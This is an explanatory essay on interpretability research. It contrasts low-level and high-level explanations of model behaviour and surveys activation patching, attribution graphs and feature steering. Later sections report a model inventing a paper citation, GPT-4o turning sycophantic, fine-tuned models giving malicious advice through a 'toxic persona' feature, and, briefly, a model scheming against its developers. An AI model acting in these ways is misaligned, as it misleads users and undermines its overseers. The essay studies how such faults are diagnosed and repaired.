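# Low-level and high-level explanations of AI model behaviour, and whether one should lead to the other

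## What it means to explain a model's behaviour

To explain an AI model's behaviour is to say why it gave a particular output. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose constants are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The variables in a low-level explanation are parts of the network, such as single weights, neurons or attention heads. In a high-level explanation, they are concepts or steps of an algorithm, each of which stands for many different states of the network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have found explanations of both kinds, but they disagree about which to look for first and how the two connect.

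Suppose someone asks a language model which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m, and the model answers 110 cm. This is wrong, because 1.2 m is 120 cm. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied such comparisons across several systems of units. Models were less accurate when the two quantities were nearly equal, and their mistakes followed a pattern. The researchers could predict which quantity a model would prefer with a simple linear formula based on two cues, the difference between the bare numerals and the difference between the scales of the units. When they altered the parts of the model's internal state that correspond to those cues, its answers shifted.

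On that evidence, one can explain the imagined mistake in two ways. One explanation is that activity in the part of the internal state that tracks the numerals pushed the output towards "110 cm" harder than activity in the part that tracks the units pushed it the other way. The other is that the model weighed "110 is far more than 1.2" against "a metre is far more than a centimetre", and the first outweighed the second, rather than relying on converting both lengths to the same unit, as a careful person would. Both explanations of the mistake can be correct. An engineer who hopes to correct the model would want the first, since it identifies a place to intervene. A pharmacist who uses the model to compare doses has no use for that information, but the second explanation gives her reason to suspect that asking it to compare 950 mg with 1 g is risky and that asking it to compare 1 g with 2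 g is much safer.

Neither explanation carries over automatically to another model that makes the same mistake. In the tests of *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had to compare numbers written in different notations after seeing one worked example. The best scored 70% and the worst 50%, which is chance. Two older ones, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always answered with whichever number came second. If one of those two did the same with lengths, it would answer 110 cm to a question that put 1.2 m first and 110 cm second. The explanation that the numerals outweighed the units would fit that answer but be false. A better-known error, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, calls for the same caution. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the way models cut text into pieces (tokens). On this account,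 "9.11" ends in the piece "11", "9.9" ends in the piece "9", and the model compares the last pieces. This is a plausible general account of how such an error could arise, but it would take an experiment on a particular model to show that the error arose that way there.

### What is inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and large models have many billions of them. When the network receives an input, it multiplies and adds numbers layer by layer, and the intermediate results are its activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. A neuron is a single unit that holds one activation, and an attention head is a component that carries information from one position in a text to another.

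A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others, so that one can calculate what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. A neural network is already such a model, complete and without measurement error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the network's owner to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will. The comparison applies only to the owner, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of many leading models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers with all this knowledge and control still do not understand the system.

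Reading a network's weights does not help explain its behaviour. The information is all there, but in too fine a detail for anyone to use. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives two reasons. The weights interact nonlinearly, so often nobody can tell in advance whether changing one of them will transform the behaviour or have no visible effect. The features a network has learned to detect in its inputs also do not map neatly onto individual weights.

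Researchers therefore look for larger units. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as the presence of a tree or the mention of a particular bridge. Features often fail to coincide with neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken them to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. There is an obvious danger of positing too freely, and the same authors, adapting criteria from the philosopher Harding, set three conditions before a pattern of activity counts as representing a property:

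- It must carry information about the property, so that one could train a classifier to read the property off the activity.
- The network must use the information, so that removing it makes performance on the task worse.
- The pattern must be able to misrepresent. If one copies the activity from an input that has the property into the run of an input that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

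A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a given behaviour. The standard small example is a pair of attention heads that perform a simple kind of copying. Given the sequence "ABABA", one head searches for an earlier "A", another attends to what came after it, and the network predicts "B". Heads that do this are called induction heads.

The second and third conditions above require an intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing what changes downstream. Zednik describes a clear example, an experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates photorealistic pictures of churches. They found units that responded to trees. Switching those units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without reducing image quality. Observing only that the units were active whenever there were trees would not have shown whether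 they affected the picture.

### Why this rather than that?

Someone who can change every part of a network must still choose which of the many causes of its behaviour to cite. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the first finding he lists is that such questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other thing. Miller calls this alternative the foil.

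He illustrates it with an invented program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle". The answer is that the animal has eight legs, and beetles have six. After further questions, the user asks why the label wasn't "octopus", since an octopus can have eight legs too. The correct answer is now that the program only classifies arthropods. The picture, the label and the program are the same for both questions, but the foil has changed from "beetle" to "octopus", which makes the explanation about legs irrelevant.

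When a model says that 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, the question "why did it get this wrong?" can mean at least three things, and the explainer has to guess which. It can mean why the model answered "110 cm" rather than "1.2 m", and the answer is that the cue from the numerals outweighed the cue from the units. It can mean why the model failed on this pair but not on 110 cm and 9 m. The cue from the numerals doesn't explain this well, since 110 is also greater than 9. A better explanation is that 110 cm and 1.2 m are close in length, and rough cues that work for large differences fail for small ones. It can also mean why this model failed when another got it right, and the answer then has to name a difference between the two models, perhaps in their training.

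Low-level explanations have foils, just as the explanations people give in conversation do. When Bau and colleagues switch off the tree units, the foil is the picture without trees, so the experiment explains why the picture has trees rather than none, but not why the trees are oaks. An intervention tests a particular contrast, and a reader who overlooks which one will take the result to explain more than it does.

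### Four things called a level

"Low-level" and "high-level" are metaphors, and the word "level" has several meanings in science. In *Levels*, the philosopher Craver (2015) recommends asking, for any use of the word, what kind of thing is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level. Discussions of neural networks use the word in at least four ways, and the answers to these questions differ for each.

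In Craver's sense of "level", one activity is at a lower level than another when it is a working part of it, meaning a part that contributes to what the whole does. His example is a pool player called Eric. Eric's hair is part of him but doesn't help explain his team's victory, whereas the contraction of a muscle contributes to his shot, and the shot contributes to the victory. Similarly, an attention head's search for an earlier "A" is one level below the circuit's completion of the pattern. These levels are local, so the attention heads in a network don't all sit at the same level, and it makes no sense to ask whether a head in one circuit is above or below a neuron in an unrelated circuit.

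Another use of "level" comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical material that runs the algorithm. Craver reads these as three descriptions of the same system, each realized by the one below. They are not related as parts to wholes, since the algorithm in a pocket calculator is not a component of the calculator's addition the way a muscle contraction is a component of a shot.

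Descriptions also differ in their degree of abstraction, or how much detail they keep. A coarse description groups together things that a finer one would distinguish. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that the degree of abstraction can vary even among descriptions of a network's physical parts. For example, some accounts of how language models retrieve facts describe only whole sub-modules, not the neurons in them. They call abstraction, physical organisation and Marr's kind of level "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one scale does not fix a position on the others.

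Finally, explanations differ in scope. An explanation may cover a single output or everything the model does of a certain kind. Miller distinguishes "everyday" explanations of particular facts from the general relationships that scientists look for. A low-level explanation can be broad, and a high-level one can be narrow. For example, the account of induction heads describes individual network components but applies to any number of repeated sequences, while "The bank's system turned her down because her income is low" explains only one woman's rejection, even though it mentions no part of any network.

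Here, an explanation is low-level or high-level depending on the kind of variable it uses. This is closely related to how abstract the explanation is, but not the same thing. A concept such as "the numeral looks larger" stands for many network states, so an explanation that uses it is always coarser than a list of activations. But "something in the middle third of the layers did it" is also very coarse, and it is still low-level because its only variable is a part of the network.

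### Marr's levels at the bank

Of the four, Marr's scheme has most influenced how people think about explaining AI. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues introduces it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers (decimal, binary or Roman numerals) and a procedure suited to that representation, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts, such as cogs or silicon.

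*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports the errors that Llama 3 8B, a small language model, made when adding numbers. Most of the errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and in sums of four to eight numbers about 80% of them affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last. This suggests that the model handles digits separately, because a model that represented each number as a quantity on a line would be expected to miss by a little. The errors are a good clue to the algorithm, and finding them didn't require looking inside the network. But the explanation remained a hypothesis until the researchers tested it on the model's internal representations.

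Zednik asks who needs which level of explanation. He considers the people who deal with a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant from data such as income, date of birth and home address. The teller who types in the data needs to know what the system does: which inputs it takes, in what format, and which output to pass on. The back-office officer who receives the value 0.794 needs to know that it means a high risk. An applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, and a regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with bad debts. Zednik classes these last three as asking why-questions in Marr's sense, which are about the fit between what the system computes and some regularity in the world. (Miller's why-questions are a wider class.) He observes that making the system transparent to these people involves "looking out"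 at the environment in which it learned, rather than looking inside it.

How and where the system works are mostly questions for its makers. Zednik thinks that even for them, individual weights are rarely the right answer to the "how" question. The system probably sorts applicants into its own categories, and he imagines one that roughly means "foolhardy". The system might use some nonlinear combination of data to put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in this category, although a bank clerk would notice nothing. An engineer who could identify the category could intervene on it. The "where" question is about the physical hardware, and it matters to those who repair the machines and sometimes to applicants and regulators, who may want to know which country the data are stored in.

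In a real bank, the questions would not divide so neatly by role. Suppose the regulator finds that foreign-born applicants fare worse, and the bank's lawyers demand a change. As Zednik himself notes, the engineers cannot make that change efficiently unless they know which internal variables carry the association, so a why-question raised by one person becomes a how-question for another. The roles do establish the more modest point that no single explanation could serve everyone involved.

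Some explanations at Marr's top level mention nothing inside the network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4, a leading model when it came out in 2023, counted the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the right answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29. The paper's preferred explanation is that developers train such models to predict the next piece of text, and "30" is presumably more common in text than "29". This explanation also predicts other failures. For example, the same model deciphered coded messages with 51% accuracy when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13% when it was not. But the explanation covers only how training shaped the network, and leaves open what the network does when it counts.

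Marr's levels fit neural networks badly in one place, the boundary between algorithm and implementation. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, as do He and colleagues. Zednik puts only hardware there, so findings about mediating units or features belong to the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the chips and the multiplication by weights at the implementation level, and the stages of computation over features at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two. One can write a cash register's program and then choose the machinery to run it, but nobody wrote a program for a trained network. Its weights are the closest thing it has to one, and they are also the parts that carry out the computation. The same circuit can therefore be placed at either level with good reason, so it is safer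 to ask which variables an explanation uses than which of Marr's levels it is at.

### "Mechanistic" and "causal" are not opposites

People often describe low-level explanations as mechanistic and high-level ones as simplifications for those who cannot follow the mechanism. Some of this confusion comes from the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. Two are social, referring either to work by members of a particular community that grew up around AI safety or to all interpretability research. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow technical meaning requires causal mechanisms that account for some or all of the path from input to output through the network's intermediate states.

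According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels of an image that matter most to a classification. He was contrasting tracing what happens inside the network with marking up its input, and the contrast had nothing to do with explanations in terms of concepts. Saphra and Wiegreffe also allow that a simplified, higher-level causal model can count as a mechanistic interpretation of a network, provided that it is faithful to the network's own causal workings.

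Others are stricter and accept only a complete causal pathway from input to output. By that standard the account of induction heads falls short, because it does not cover how the network recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to (1) concern the network itself rather than the surrounding software, such as search tools or the prompts a company adds, (2) refer to things that are really there rather than convenient fictions, (3) trace a continuous causal chain, and (4) be open to refutation. Only the second requirement could exclude high-level explanations, and it excludes only those whose concepts correspond to nothing in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do want explanations at Marr's algorithmic and computational levels, detailed enough that one could imagine running them as a program.

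A complaint from the opposite side is that much low-level work is not mechanistic enough. Vilas and colleagues object that many studies find a component with a causal effect on some behaviour but do not explain what the component does or how it works together with others. For example, the finding that switching off a neuron ruins a model's answer is causal and low-level, but it reveals little about the mechanism that produces the answer.

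These definitions differ in strictness, but under all of them a mechanistic explanation cites internal causes of the output and how they are organised, and it can do so at any level of detail. Both low-level and high-level explanations can be causal or merely correlational. The claim about the tree units, for example, is low-level and supported by an intervention. If Bau and colleagues had only recorded that the units were active when trees were present, they would have had a low-level correlation.

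High-level claims divide in the same way. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read arithmetic expressions such as (5-((2-3)+7)) from left to right. One procedure works out each bracket as it closes. Another removes the brackets and flips the signs where needed. Both give -1, but after the "3" the running value should be -1 under the first procedure and 6 under the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read the running value from the first network's activations, and the readings fitted the sign-flipping procedure better. This explanation is high-level because its variables are steps of an algorithm. But the researchers read the value without changing it, so the evidence suggests but does not show that the network's answer depends on it. In their study of how a network compares quantities, Sasaki and colleagues changed the internal states that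 correspond to the two cues, and the network's answers changed.

A statement like "it went by the numerals instead of converting the units" can be a causal claim about a network, and experiments can test it just as they can test a claim about an attention head. It needs a rule for which states of the network count as "going by the numerals", and interventions on those states must have the effects the statement implies. The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. Matching the model's answers is not enough, since two different procedures can give the same answers, as the two ways of working out (5-((2-3)+7)) do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model agree in their outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also agree in the intermediate steps.

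## Mechanistic explanations and the search for faults

An engineer can sometimes correct a model without knowing anything about its internals, for example by training it on better data. But then she doesn't know what was wrong, and she may struggle to tell whether she has removed the fault or only hidden it. A low-level explanation could show her which parts of the network produced the failure, so that she could change those parts and leave the rest alone.

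To find a fault in this way, the engineer first has to reproduce the failure, since she can't study something that happens only once. She then looks for a nearly identical input on which the model succeeds, and locates the parts of the model where the two runs differ in a way that accounts for the different answers. She changes those parts, checks that the failure goes away, and runs the model on many other inputs to check that nothing else has broken. This last check is easy to neglect, but without it, a change that stopped a model from inventing facts by making it refuse every question would look like a success.

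### Activation patching

The most direct way to locate the parts that matter is activation patching. Suppose a model is asked which is longer, (A) 110 cm or (B) 1.2 m, and wrongly picks A, but correctly picks B when B is 9.2 m. An engineer runs the model on the 9.2 m question and stores its activations. She then runs it on the 1.2 m question, but at one place in the network, such as the output of one attention head at one position in the text, she overwrites the activation with the stored one and lets the run continue. If the model now picks B, that place carries information that makes the difference between the wrong answer and the right one. She repeats this for each place she wants to test. Replacing an internal value from one input's run with the value from another input's run is called an interchange intervention.

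A patch can be informative even if the answer stays the same, so engineers usually measure how far it moves the model's preference. For example, a model might score answer B as 2 points below answer A on the failing question and 3 points above it on the successful one. If the patch raises B to 1 point below A on the failing question, it has closed 1 point of the 5-point gap between the two runs, or 20%.

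Some places pass this test trivially. If the engineer overwrites the first activation at the digit that differs, the model will pick B, but only because she has effectively asked it the other question. The useful results come from later in the network, where they show which parts carry the difference to the answer. The results also depend on which question she compares with the failure. If she suspected the unit conversion, she would use a question in which B is 120 cm, and she might find different parts.

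She can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the failing run into the successful one to see what breaks it. The two directions can give different results. If a network has two routes to the right answer, restoring either may be enough to produce it, while breaking only one has no effect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a similar substitution with groups of features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly completed it with "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reached the capital at least partly by working out the state, rather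 than only by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

### How an attribution graph is made

Patching shows that a place in the model matters, but not what the information there is about or how it got there. An attribution graph is meant to show both. It maps which features influenced which others and the output on a single prompt, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

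Besides attention heads, language models contain layers of neurons called MLPs, which process the information at each position in the text. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, the researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the MLPs' output from the model's internal state. Training penalises both errors and the use of many features at once, so only about a hundred features are active at each position, and many of these respond to something a person can recognise. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

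The substitute is imperfect. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs left the top prediction for the next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. So for each prompt they want to explain, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes". The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each of the others, at their values from the original run. With both adjustments, the altered model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

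Holding attention fixed (along with some scaling factors) also makes influence easy to calculate. The direct influence of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the later feature. These contributions add up to the later feature's total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

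Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes those that matter little to the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones into supernodes. They then suppress or boost the features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph, because the graph describes the substitute, which might work differently. Outsiders can do the same with some open models using *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that builds the graphs and lets users set features to any value.

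In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, through features for saying that word's first letter.

### What the graph leaves out

In the same graph, "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph takes as given. The same omission makes these graphs a poor tool for studying induction heads. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model drew on that word because it came after "Aunt". When the model correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended,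 the graph leads back to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how 1945 came to be marked as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and added the results to the graphs, so the gap is now smaller.

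Error nodes cause a different problem, because nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. The researchers gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike typical prompts. That is unfortunate for anyone looking for faults, since strange inputs are a natural place to find them.

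Even a graph with few error nodes might describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues predicted the effects of changing features reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Their checks on individual graphs were also coarse, usually changing whole groups of features at once. They tried each change at several layers and reported the layer where the effect was greatest, which makes it easier to confirm a graph than to refute it.

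The labels can be wrong too. In a study of addition, researchers at first labelled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on every sum in the range they studied. They couldn't do that for a feature that seems to represent something like an unfamiliar name. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

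### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented an answer

One of those successes is the diagnosis of a familiar fault. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model guessed at all in Karpathy's case instead of admitting ignorance. They weren't much interested in why it chose that particular paper, since a famous paper in his field is a sensible guess.

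The researchers started with two simpler questions: which sport Michael Jordan plays, and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known sportsman, and the model apologised that it could find no definite record of him. In the attribution graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation with a user switch these on, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. In the Jordan question, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball".

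An attribution graph of the Jordan question would not normally have revealed this, because the graphs show only active features and the important fact is that the "can't answer" features were suppressed. The researchers knew to look for these features because they had seen them in the Batkin question. Comparing a failure with a near-identical success is good practice in any search for a fault, but here the method could hardly have worked without a comparison.

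The researchers then tested the diagnosis by changing the features' activity. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport (sometimes chess). When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". In the Karpathy question, several of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model refused. The model probably invented the paper because it recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to suppress its default refusal, although it hadn't learned which papers he had written.

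Some results didn't fit the explanation. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism.

The experiments diagnosed the fault but do not show how to repair it. Turning the "known answer" features down permanently would make the model invent fewer papers, but the Jordan result shows that it would also hedge on some questions it can answer. A proper repair would need to separate recognising a name from knowing the fact in question.

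### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers made more progress with a different fault. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o (given the finished model some extra training) on computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

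Here the researchers compared two models rather than two prompts. They ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features much as a transcoder does. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen and selected 1,000 of the highest. They then steered the original model with each one, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, and looked for malicious answers. Because strong steering can also make answers incoherent, they limited its strength so that no more than 10% of answers were. They found ten features that could make the original model misaligned when added and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

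The most powerful of the ten responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the others responded to sarcasm or satire. In the researchers' explanation, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too.

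The toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% was bad, while the ordinary tests still gave a misalignment score of 0%. It also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the sets of training data the team examined.

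A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code was then trained on secure code to repair it. After 35 training steps, with a little over a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. The model trained on health advice mostly stopped giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

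This repair doesn't use the toxic persona feature, so an engineer who had never looked inside GPT-4o could have tried it. The feature helped explain the fault and gave early warning of it. It also suggests why so little good data might be enough. If the model's usual character is still there, a little retraining may restore it. Subtracting the feature's direction, by contrast, requires knowing where to intervene. Doing so reduced misalignment, but the researchers had to limit the strength of the subtraction to keep the answers coherent. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes preventing emergent misalignment by blocking selected features.

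A feature found by examining an already misaligned model could be a symptom of the misalignment rather than a cause. Steering partly addresses this concern, since adding the feature to a healthy model makes it misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) went further by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model had been trained, then intervening on them, with matched random directions as a control. It concludes that the fine-tuning draws on something that was already there. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in several other models. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. Most of the features with the largest changes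 had no apparent connection with alignment, however, so a researcher reading down the list would have had to pass over many irrelevant ones.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and were comparing models separated by only a brief period of training. Someone auditing a new model would often have none of these advantages.

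### Does finding the place help with the repair?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the place where a network stores a fact is also the place to change it. Earlier researchers had looked for stored facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject of a sentence, then restored activations one location at a time to see which brought back the right answer. These were often in the MLPs of the middle layers, which encouraged others to edit weights there when they wanted to replace one fact with another.

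Hase and colleagues found that they could also change facts by editing weights outside the layers that causal tracing identified. Causal tracing did not show which MLP layer would be best to edit to override a fact. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better. An engineer would have done better to find a layer that generally worked and use it for every fact than to trace each fact separately.

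Causal tracing finds places in a model where restoring information is enough to bring back an answer. Someone editing the model wants a place where a change will override the answer and disturb little else, and these may not be the same places. Similarly, someone can correctly trace a house's tap water to a reservoir, but the best place to cut off that one house is the valve outside it.

Changing the toxic persona feature did change the model's behaviour, but Wang and colleagues selected that feature partly because steering with it worked. They first looked for features that had become more active, which gave them 1,000 candidates, and they had to intervene on those to find the ten that mattered most. Their study therefore supports using internal findings to narrow the search and experiments to decide what is worth changing. It doesn't show that an engineer can work out the right repair from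 a description of the network alone.

Another approach is to build networks whose parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models in which most of the weights are zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact made performance on its task collapse, so the circuit was necessary for the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This is an exception to the rule that reading weights is hopeless, but it applies only to networks designed to be readable.

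Small, separate circuits should make repairs safer, because a change to one is less likely to disturb another. But breaking a behaviour by disabling its circuit is much easier than correcting it. The models people use are also not built to have such circuits. Some weight-sparse models have been trained together with "bridges", which translate between their internal states and those of an existing ordinary model, in the hope of applying findings from one to the other.

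### How engineers use explanations

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of how people use explanation tools. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers in several fields use them mainly for debugging and developing models, and Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trust them too much and misuse them. Both studies predate attribution graphs, so they don't show how people use those. But a graph with a few neatly labelled boxes seems at least as likely to make people overconfident, especially if they haven't seen the thousands of connections it leaves out.

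One safeguard is to test an explanation in a way that could prove it wrong. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards to suit the results. Before trying a change, an engineer can likewise write down what it should and shouldn't affect.

Many engineers manage without such tools. Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles to readers. Even organisations with personalised systems rarely made explanation a priority, and they often put daily operations first.

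The same is true of some faults in leading language models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses how GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or used one in the repair. Potts is an interpretability researcher, and he gives examples of internal analysis that did lead to better models. In 2013, for instance, a new method of visualising what a network responds to helped Zeiler and Fergus find a better image classifier. But he says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious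 long-term investment.

### Complete understanding or useful results

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much low-level understanding to aim for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability among its six main orientations. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious kind, which aims to understand completely how networks work. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue that goal but announced in 2025 that it was turning to the pragmatic kind.

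Gao compares the usual way of investigating models to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals only a little, and a programmer can form a misleading picture from them. A debugger lets her inspect the program's state directly, and she may see at once that several of her assumptions were false. Gao thinks direct inspection matters most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model that is scheming against its developers behaves just like one that isn't. He also argues that an engineer who knows why a fix works has a better idea of when it will stop working, which is important if future models are very different from today's.

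Gao also believes progress is measurable. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple grammatical behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his group trained new models to be interpretable rather than explaining existing ones. He also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

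A critic of Gao's position replied that nobody could hold a complete explanation in their head, because a capable model absorbs so much detail about the world. Even to answer one question with certainty, an engineer would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might make the answer wrong. This is also hard in practice because of what researchers call self-repair. When someone disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the disabled part may look unimportant when it isn't.

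Nanda and his colleagues say that complete understanding still seems far off, that partial understanding has already been useful, and that powerful AI may arrive too soon to wait for more. They don't claim that complete understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. They also think researchers easily fool themselves without a practical test. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and got them to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, but this taught them little about whether the tools were useful. They learned more by trying them on particular tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part the detectors didn't.

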